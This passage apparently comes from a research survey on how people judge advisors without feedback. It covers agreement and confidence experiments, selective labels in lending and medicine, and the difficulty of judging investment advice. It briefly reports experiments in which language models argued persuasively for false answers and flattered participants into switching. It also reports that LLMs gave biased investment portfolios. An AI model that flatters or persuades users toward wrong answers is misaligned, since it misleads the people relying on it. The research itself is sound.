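People without feedback have one other source of evidence, which is whether the advisor agrees with them. Suppose a learner is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b, their errors are unrelated and each question has two possible answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

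| Learner's chance of being right | Agreement with an advisor who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an advisor who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 95% | 77% | 59% |

A learner who is usually right can identify the better advisor by counting how often each one agrees with them, but this is slow. With feedback, the learner needs about 27 questions per advisor for a 95% chance that the better one has the higher score. Without feedback, a learner who is right 70% of the time needs about 200. About 35 are enough if the learner uses only questions on which they are justifiably 95% sure.

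Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people judge an advisor roughly by how often the advisor agrees with them, giving more weight to the answers they are confident in. Someone who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong, while someone who is guessing learns little about an advisor from a disagreement. Weighting by confidence also lets people discover that an advisor is better than they are, which they cannot do by only counting agreements.

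In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots after seeing them for about a sixth of a second. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Four simulated advisors with human faces and voices then gave their opinions. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone.

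Even without the tone, the more accurate advisors changed participants' answers more. Participants also rated the more accurate advisors higher, but those differences fell just short of statistical significance. The two groups did not differ reliably, though with only 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from feedback.

Jones and colleagues' design removed the evidence that agreement would normally provide, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict with this. In the first four conversations, every model agreed with two of the participant's confident answers and disagreed with the other two, whether the model was always right or always wrong. Participants' confidence wasn't much of a guide on those questions either. They got about half of all the questions right, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, which puts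 even their most confident answers in the second row of the table. They also met one advisor four times before the final question, while each of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors appeared 100 times.

Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants, who estimated the dates of historical events, also learned something about their advisors without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe three clues that could have helped them. An advisor might give a very wide range of dates, which suggests ignorance, or a plainly absurd date, such as 1450 for the US Constitution. A closer guess, such as 1778, might jog the memory of someone who half knows the date. A choice between two answers offers fewer such clues, and a fluent argument can make a poor answer sound plausible.

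The arguments did give participants in the language-model experiments some evidence. In first conversations, before the model had a track record, participants switched to a true answer 82% of the time and to a false one 60% of the time. This gap was substantial when participants began with high confidence, almost vanished when they were unsure, and did not appear with bare hints. Yet people who had resisted a model's false arguments several times were no less likely to follow it on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

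### When agreement misleads

Agreement is good evidence only if the advisor's errors are unrelated to the learner's. Two people who read the same mistaken article will agree and both be wrong. The same may happen when an AI system has learned from the sources its user reads.

In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, because it tended to be right when the participant was wrong. Another was right only 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. This second advisor agreed with about 79% of participants' correct answers and 83% of their incorrect ones, so its agreement should have made participants slightly less confident.

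Participants who received no feedback rated advisors by how often the advisors agreed with them, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on how they revised their answers, but agreement had a larger one. Participants who received feedback trusted the accurate advisors more, but when two advisors were equally accurate, they still preferred the one who agreed with them more often.

A third experiment used three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One was most likely to support correct answers that participants already felt sure of, and another was most likely to support correct answers they were unsure of. Support is more useful when people are unsure, because they have little need of it otherwise. With feedback, participants trusted the more useful advisor most. Without feedback, they gave their highest ratings to the advisor who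 supported answers they were sure of, although the difference between the ratings of these two advisors was not statistically reliable.

A learner who has no results to judge advisors by therefore risks choosing ones who share the learner's own mistakes. Asking more such advisors makes this worse, because each one who agrees seems to confirm the others.

### How far one recommendation moves people

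An AI system often gives a recommendation without stating how likely it is to be right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how people respond to such recommendations. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the recommendations.) In the experiment, 377 people each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they stated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI recommendation that read "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and stated the probability again. A proper scoring rule determined their bonus, so honest answers paid best.

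On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a strong opinion, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong opinion.

Bayes' rule usually gives a different pattern. If the AI is right 75% of the time for both age groups, and its errors are unrelated to the participant's, a recommendation of "over 21" should raise an estimate of 50% to 75%, but an estimate of 5% to only about 14%. It should also raise an estimate of 70% to about 88%. In the experiment, people whose initial estimate was above about 62% did not change it on average when the AI recommended "over 21".

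A simple rule fits this behaviour better. The person reads "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50%, and if their own estimate is lower, they move it part of the way to 50%. Someone who moves a quarter of the way would go from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 42.5%, but would stay at 70%, which already satisfies the claim.

This is not clearly irrational for participants who did not know how accurate the AI was. Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants the AI's accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation to people in each age group, and the pattern was the same. But even those participants did not know how much the AI's errors overlapped with their own, which the correct calculation also requires. The experiment does show that people got little from an AI that agreed with them, even though agreement from a fairly accurate source is also evidence.

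### Confident advisors

An advisor that overpromises often does so by sounding sure. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested whether sounding sure makes an advisor more credible. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their faces. A fictional advisor, said to have seen full-length pictures, gave its own estimates and stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence in them. Its first five estimates were either all right or all wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They later rated the advisor's credibility from 1 to 5.

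| Advisor | Sounded sure | Sounded unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Being shown to be wrong therefore hurt the confident advisor's ratings more. This matches earlier experiments by Tenney and others with imaginary court cases, in which an error did more damage to a confident witness than to a hesitant one. But the penalty appeared only in the ratings. When participants revised their estimates for five more photographs, how far they moved depended on the advisor's earlier accuracy, not its earlier confidence. Participants still gave an average weight of 0.54 to advisors that had been wrong five times in a row.

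In a second study, with 377 new participants, some people received no feedback. They gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and hesitant ones 0.60, and the advisors' accuracy made no difference. Others could give up one lottery ticket to learn how accurate the advisor's next estimate was. A perfect estimate earned two tickets. Only 44% of them ever did this, and they chose feedback on about 22% of the occasions when they could.

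Buying so little feedback may have been sensible. It arrived after the participant's final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs, and there were only five in all. Participants' choice of whom to check is harder to justify, because confident advisors were more persuasive but less likely to be checked. Of the participants with a hesitant advisor, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Those who never bought feedback gave confident advisors about twice as much weight as hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), while confidence made no difference to those who did. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the feedback itself may not have caused this contrast.

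When customers judge advisors by their confidence, advisors who sell advice have a reason to overstate it. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which advisors were overconfident, their overconfidence helped them sell advice, and competition made them more overconfident. Competition can encourage honesty under the zero-sum scores described earlier because those scores depend on accuracy, but competition for customers who judge by confidence encourages overconfidence.

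How an advisor expresses confidence may also affect how much trust it loses when that confidence proves unjustified. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in other ways. In Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2018), Meikle said that candidates who showed excessive confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after people learned that it was unjustified. One explanation is that results can contradict a statement such as "I am 95% sure" but not a firm manner, which doesn't commit the advisor to any claim.

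An advisor's stated confidence is useful when it is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. One of Pescetelli and Yeung's dot-counting advisors was right only 60% of the time. It said "I'm sure" half the time and was always right when it did, but when it said "I think", it was right only 20% of the time. A learner who followed its advice when it was sure and chose the opposite answer when it was not would be right 90% of the time, more often than one who always followed an advisor with 80% accuracy. Participants gave more weight to advisors whose confidence matched their accuracy, even without feedback.

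These experiments on confidence did not involve language models, and the language-model experiments did not vary how confident the model sounded. The researchers instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible whichever side they argued, so participants could learn nothing from a confident tone. Flattery was the clearest sign of a successful conversation. The odds of a switch were about two and a half times as high when the model flattered the participant in its first message. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the switches.

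### People compared with the learning rules

People's trust in the models started high and fell after visible errors. In Experiment 4, a perfect record raised the share of participants who switched only slightly, from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, not a significant change. This pattern of trust resembles the optimistic rules described earlier, but only while people keep seeing results that can correct their optimism. Participants without feedback followed bad advice and never saw the harm it did.

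The speed of correction is harder to compare. After a single test, an auction in which every advisor starts with a wealth of 1 would drop an advisor that promised 0.9 and delivered nothing, as long as a rival reliably offered more than 0.1. More than half of the participants in Experiment 1 still took the model's answer after four failures. But they had no rival advisor, only their own weak guess, and they may have brought years of good experience with other chatbots.

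The best evidence on whether people deliberately test advisors comes from Sah and colleagues, whose participants seldom paid for feedback, and did so least often when the advisor sounded sure. An upper-confidence-bound rule would ignore the advisor's tone and test whichever advisor had the most uncertain record, as long as that advisor might still prove the best. However, paying to check an advisor is different from following doubtful advice to see what happens. In the language-model experiments, participants could not choose whom to consult or whether to consult anyone. That may matter, because two user studies in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people follow an AI's predictions less when the predictions appear automatically than when they have asked for them.

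None of these experiments shows whether people return too slowly to an advisor they have dropped. The nearest evidence is Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In the usual design, participants can't get stuck as the greedy learner did, because they hear the advice in every round, and those who get feedback can judge it whether or not they followed it. They have full feedback or none, never bandit feedback. To find out whether people abandon good advisors after bad luck, researchers would have to let participants choose one advisor in each round and hide what the others' advice would have earned.

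## Medical and financial advice: what outcomes reveal

Banks and hospitals often have to judge advice from records with selective labels. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a doctor sees a test result only if the test is done. These records provide even less information than bandit feedback because a refusal brings no observation, as Wei points out.

### How a good record can mislead

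Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank gains 10 from each repaid loan and loses 50 on each default. 500 applicants have a 5% chance of defaulting, 300 have a 10% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. The bank's staff lend to the first two groups but refuse the third, because in interviews they notice warning signs that aren't in the application files. Three AI advisors read the same files, and the bank checks their recommendations against the loans it made.

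| Advisor | Loans recommended | Default rate on record | True default rate | Bank's profit from following the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3,500 |
| Balanced | 800 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 4,700 |
| Lenient | 1,000 | 6.9% | 13.5% | 1,900 |

The cautious advisor has the lowest default rate, but only because it turns away 300 applicants who would have been profitable on average. The lenient advisor's record is as good as the balanced advisor's because the staff overruled its worst recommendations. If the bank replaced its staff with the lenient advisor, its default rate would nearly double.

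The error can be much larger. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly trained a credit score on its own past loans. About 1.4% of the loans the score favoured appeared to be bad when it was tested only on applicants the lender had accepted, but the true figure among new applicants was about 21%.

A learner that trains on such records may also become more certain of a rule without testing it. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), everyone the decision maker accepts turns out well, and rejected cases provide no outcomes that could count against the existing rule, so the data always favour its most extreme version.

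In medicine, a decision can also create the outcome that seems to justify it. If doctors expect a patient in a coma to die and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the forecast looks correct. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who had suffered cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), it was unclear whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited treatment or another event, such as organ failure, had intervened. If an AI system assumes that none of those patients would have recovered, it largely learns to predict when doctors limit treatment. Its predictions may then lead doctors to limit treatment for similar patients.

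In an earlier study, three to five experts reviewed each unclear case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment. Shen and colleagues used these estimates to check the predictions of AI models. Some models ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave quite different predictions for the others. When the researchers trained their own model to match the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes.

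Expert estimates are the only evidence available for many of these patients, but they are opinions, and the experts may share the pessimism that led to the original decision. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) face the same difficulty in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, where their method learns from experts' past decisions wherever the experts seem to agree. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that the recorded data alone cannot rule this out.

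### Outcomes that appear anyway

A missed diagnosis sometimes becomes apparent later. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery. They trained an AI model on two-thirds of the 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital over six years, then used it to find possible mistakes in the remaining third.

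The results showed whether the test had been worthwhile for the patients who had it. Testing cost about $90,000 on average per year of life saved, which seems acceptable by common American standards. But 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, because doctors were testing many patients with little chance of a blockage.

It was harder to tell whether doctors had failed to test patients who needed it. The model rated many untested patients as high-risk, but the doctors might have had information that was missing from the model's data. When the researchers added electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. Filling in the missing test results with the model's original predictions would therefore have exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

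Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Those the model rated high-risk had serious heart problems at a rate above the threshold at which medical guidelines call for testing, and a third of these events were fatal. The doctors had probably overlooked the risk, rather than skipped the test because patients were too frail for treatment, since many of these patients had not even had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless.

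This remedy works only if a later event would reveal a mistake whichever decision the doctor made. It would not work well for a refused loan, because even if the applicant later defaulted on a loan from another lender, that loan could have had different terms.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Hospital staff test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose when to have an emergency. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived at similar times but met staff with different testing habits. Patients as a whole did no better on shifts with more testing, but among high-risk patients, more testing reduced heart attacks and irregular heartbeats by 41.9% over the following year, and deaths by 34.7%. The comparison assumes that staff who tested more did not also give better care in other ways, and that the shifts received similar patients. The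 patients' recorded characteristics were largely similar across shifts.

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues evaluated an algorithm with a method called "contraction", which uses differences between decision makers. Suppose a bank randomly divides 2,000 loan applicants between two officers. The lenient officer approves 900 of her 1,000 applicants, and 90 of them default. The strict officer approves 600 of his, and 48 default. To test an algorithm against the strict officer, the bank does the following.

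1. It takes the lenient officer's 900 approved loans, whose outcomes it knows.
2. It asks the algorithm to rank these borrowers by risk, and removes the 300 it considers riskiest.
3. It counts the defaults among the 600 who remain.

If 36 of the 600 defaulted, the algorithm would have had 12 fewer defaults than the strict officer from the same number of loans. The bank can make this comparison without guessing whether any refused applicant would have repaid.

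The comparison is fair only if chance decides which officer sees which applicant. If the lenient officer works in a richer district, her borrowers may default less often for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement. The bank also cannot learn whether the 100 applicants she refused would have repaid, and the algorithm might have approved some of them. A bank whose officers are all strict can therefore test only advice that is stricter than theirs.

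In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people before trial.

### Setting limits on what nobody saw

When outcomes are missing, a learner can still calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of applicants would default if it approved everyone. Of the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants, 90 defaulted and 100 were refused loans. The default rate would be 9% if all 100 would have repaid and 19% if all would have defaulted. The strict officer refused 400 people, so the range for his applicants is much wider, from 4.8% to 44.8%. Because applicants were assigned to the officers at random, the lenient officer's narrower range applies to both groups,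 apart from sampling error. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves a general result of this kind, in which the most lenient decision maker provides the tightest lower limit.

The bank can narrow the range by assuming something about the people it refused. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) assumes a limit on how much default rates can differ between accepted and refused applicants who look the same on paper. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the lenient officer's applicants look the same on paper. Those she approved defaulted at a rate of 10%. If those she refused would have defaulted at a rate between 10% and 30%, the overall rate must lie between 10% and 12%.

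Anyone who doubts the assumption can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The overall default rate stays below 15% unless at least 60% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, which is 50 percentage points above the rate for approved applicants. Rambachan and colleagues call such a figure the "breakdown" level. They applied it to personal loans at a large Australian bank, where a standard credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences between applicants would have to be for this gap in accuracy to disappear, and left readers to judge whether differences of that size were plausible.

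A regulator may want to know how good the current algorithm is and whether a better one exists. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. An algorithm is on the "frontier" if no other algorithm is more accurate for one group, or treats the groups more equally, without doing worse in some other respect.

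When some outcomes are missing, whether an algorithm is on the frontier can depend on what we assume about them. Liu and colleagues show how to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This result applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means that both groups receive each decision at the same rate.

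Locating the frontier exactly requires two further assumptions. First, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with missing outcomes must be no different on average from the others. Second, every kind of person must have some chance of having their outcome recorded. A bank that always refuses a certain kind of applicant violates the second assumption, and no statistical method can make up for the missing outcomes.

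### Making deliberate exceptions

The bank can collect that evidence by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. Wei calculates when this is worthwhile in a simplified case where all applicants look alike. Suppose the bank gains 0.3 from a repaid loan and loses 0.7 on a default, so it breaks even if 70% of borrowers repay. Its evidence so far is two repayments in three loans, which suggests a repayment rate of 67%.

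One more loan would lose 0.03 on average. But it has a two-in-three chance of being repaid, and repayment would raise the estimated rate to 75%, making every later loan worth 0.05. If the bank values each loan at 99% of the one before, those later loans would together be worth about 5. Including the later loans, the expected gain from making this one is more than 3.

The bank should be lenient at first and become stricter as evidence accumulates. After enough defaults, it should stop lending to these applicants for good, even though it might be wrong about them. But Wei finds that if the bank cares equally about all future loans, however far off, it should always keep some chance of approving an applicant.

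Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender to test such exceptions. They identified 787 applicants whom loan officers had rejected but considered close to acceptable. Software then picked 325 of them at random for the officers to approve. The officers approved only 53% of these, partly because their pay depended on repayment. The researchers found some evidence that the additional loans were profitable, though less so than the lender's ordinary loans. This supported the managers' suspicion that their staff were too strict.

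Because the officers could ignore the software, the experiment tested the effect of encouraging them to lend more and did not show how the applicants they still refused would have behaved. It also measured how the loans affected borrowers' lives, information that would not be in a bank's own records. Six to twelve months later, the applicants the software had picked were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry, although they reported more stress and depression.

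Even complete repayment records would have left out these effects. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues warn in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) that recorded outcomes are often substitutes for what a decision maker cares about. For example, a hospital might measure medical need by the cost of a patient's care, but people can need care they never receive.

Exceptions can be fairly cheap when the stakes are small. A lender needs about 250 randomly approved loans to estimate a default rate of around 20% to within 5 percentage points. The median loan in the South African experiment was $127, so 250 loans would mean lending about $32,000, most of which borrowers would repay.

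Random approvals also let lenders check the other remedies. Kozodoi and colleagues used such data from the lender Monedo and found that 23.9% of the loans picked by an ordinary credit score were bad. The figure rose to 31.4% when they trained the score as if every refused applicant would have defaulted. It was 22.1% with their own method, which assigned likely outcomes to selected refused applicants.

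They were more successful at estimating how well a score would perform. They gave each refused applicant an estimated chance of default, simulated outcomes many times from these chances and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. A lender may therefore gain more from knowing how unreliable a score's advice is than from trying to improve the score with guesses about the missing outcomes.

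### What a trial can teach that one doctor cannot

A doctor cannot ethically operate on random patients to complete the records. But when doctors do not know which of two approaches is better, they can randomly assign each patient to one or the other. With enough patients, the two groups are alike on average before treatment, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from the treatment.

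The Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening shows why doctors need to pool their evidence. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms.

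If 7 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a radiologist who reads the scans of 5,000 women a year would see about 35 cancers a year. She would need about 21 years to see as many as there would be in a trial of 106,000 women. Even then, she could compare outcomes with and without AI only if she had used AI for a random half of the women and followed all of them afterwards.

Screening has its own selective labels, because a woman whose scan looks clear does not have a biopsy. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that doctors found between screenings, many of which the screening had missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, so a clear fall in cancers between screenings would have been stronger evidence that the AI was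 helping radiologists catch dangerous ones earlier.

The trial supports a general policy of using AI in screening, but a radiologist can't use its results to decide whether to believe the AI about a particular scan. Trials with deliberately wrong advice show why that matters. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

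Doctors given correct AI advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, but it evidently did not fully protect them from the errors. Every doctor had AI advice, so the trial could not show whether they would have done better without it.

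Patients may also fail to benefit from an advisor that knows the answer. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used any other sources they chose. The models date from 2024, and later ones may be easier to use, but the gap shows that an advisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much people will gain from consulting it.

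### Why investment returns say so little

An investor gets nearly full feedback, unlike a doctor or a bank, but can still need more than a lifetime to tell a good investment advisor from a lucky one.

Suppose one advisor's recommendations earn 1 percentage point a year more on average than another's, and the difference between their returns has a volatility (a standard deviation) of 15 percentage points a year. Over T years, luck shifts the average difference by about 15/√T points. For an advantage of 1 point to stand out from luck at the usual 95% level, it must be 1.96 times as large as this, so

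T = (1.96 × 15 / 1)² ≈ 860 years.

Advisors who recommend similar investments are easier to compare, because market movements affect both advisors' returns and largely cancel out. The table shows how the answer changes with the volatility of the difference between their returns, assuming that returns follow a bell curve and one year's luck doesn't affect the next.

| Volatility of the difference | Chance that the better advisor is behind after 10 years | Years needed to tell them apart |
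|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42% | 860 |
| 5% | 26% | 96 |
| 2% | 6% | 15 |

An investor who compares raw returns may also credit an advisor with the market's gains. If the market rises by 22% and an advisor's clients gain 20%, the clients may feel well advised even though they would have done better in a fund that tracked the market. With many advisors, some will have impressive records by chance. Among 1,000 advisors who each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about one will beat it ten years in a row.

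Clients who can't learn from returns may judge an advisor by whatever they can check. In an online experiment on financial advice, reported in *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to trust advisors who had begun with good advice on an easy topic, and that this trust carried over to poor advice on harder topics. An advisor who wants to exploit trust can therefore earn it easily by telling clients things they already know to be true.

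Researchers can avoid the problem of noisy returns by judging the advice itself. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to American financial advisors. Some claimed to have chased recent high returns, while others claimed to hold a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio already. The advisors often failed to correct clients' mistakes and encouraged mistakes that benefited the advisors themselves. They recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients whose portfolios needed no change.

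AI advisors don't necessarily avoid these faults. *Biased Echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) examined the portfolios that language models suggested to private investors and found more risk on all five of its measures: concentration in particular countries, concentration in particular industries, chasing recent trends, active management and fees. Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly worked. A language model can repeat the habits of investors and advisors in its training data without earning a commission.

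Fees are the easiest part of financial advice to judge, because the client can know them in advance. If investments earn 5% a year before a 1% fee, $100,000 grows to about $324,000 in 30 years, instead of $432,000 without the fee. The client can calculate this in a minute, but finding out from returns whether the advisor's skill justified the fee could take centuries.

### How the two fields differ

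Medical outcomes often arrive sooner than financial ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could learn about missed heart problems within 30 days. A person saving for retirement may wait decades, and by then the advisor may have retired and the advice may no longer apply. Lending falls in between, since most of the South African loans lasted four months and a lender could try a new rule several times a year.

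Medical mistakes are usually harder to reverse than financial ones. A decision to withdraw life support cannot be reversed once the patient has died, but an investor can usually sell an unsuitable fund the next day. Financial advice is therefore safer to test, as long as the client starts with a small sum and avoids investments with heavy exit charges. But evidence about a financial advisor's quality comes slowly, so a client may stay with a poor one until the losses are permanent in practice. For example, someone who discovers at 65 that fees have taken a quarter of their savings no longer has the decades they had at 35 to rebuild them.

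Advisors' incentives distort advice in both fields. An advisor who earns more from expensive funds has a reason to recommend them. Loan officers whose pay depends on repayment have a reason to refuse applicants who would be profitable on average. A hospital that earns money from each test has a reason to test too much, but this incentive cannot easily explain why doctors also failed to test many high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute the missed tests partly to errors of judgement, such as giving too much weight to obvious symptoms like chest pain.

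A remedy aimed only at incentives can therefore backfire. Doctors who order few tests waste less money on low-risk patients, but they also miss more high-risk ones. A hospital that rewarded doctors for ordering the fewest tests would see the savings in its accounts, but its test records would not show the resulting missed diagnoses.
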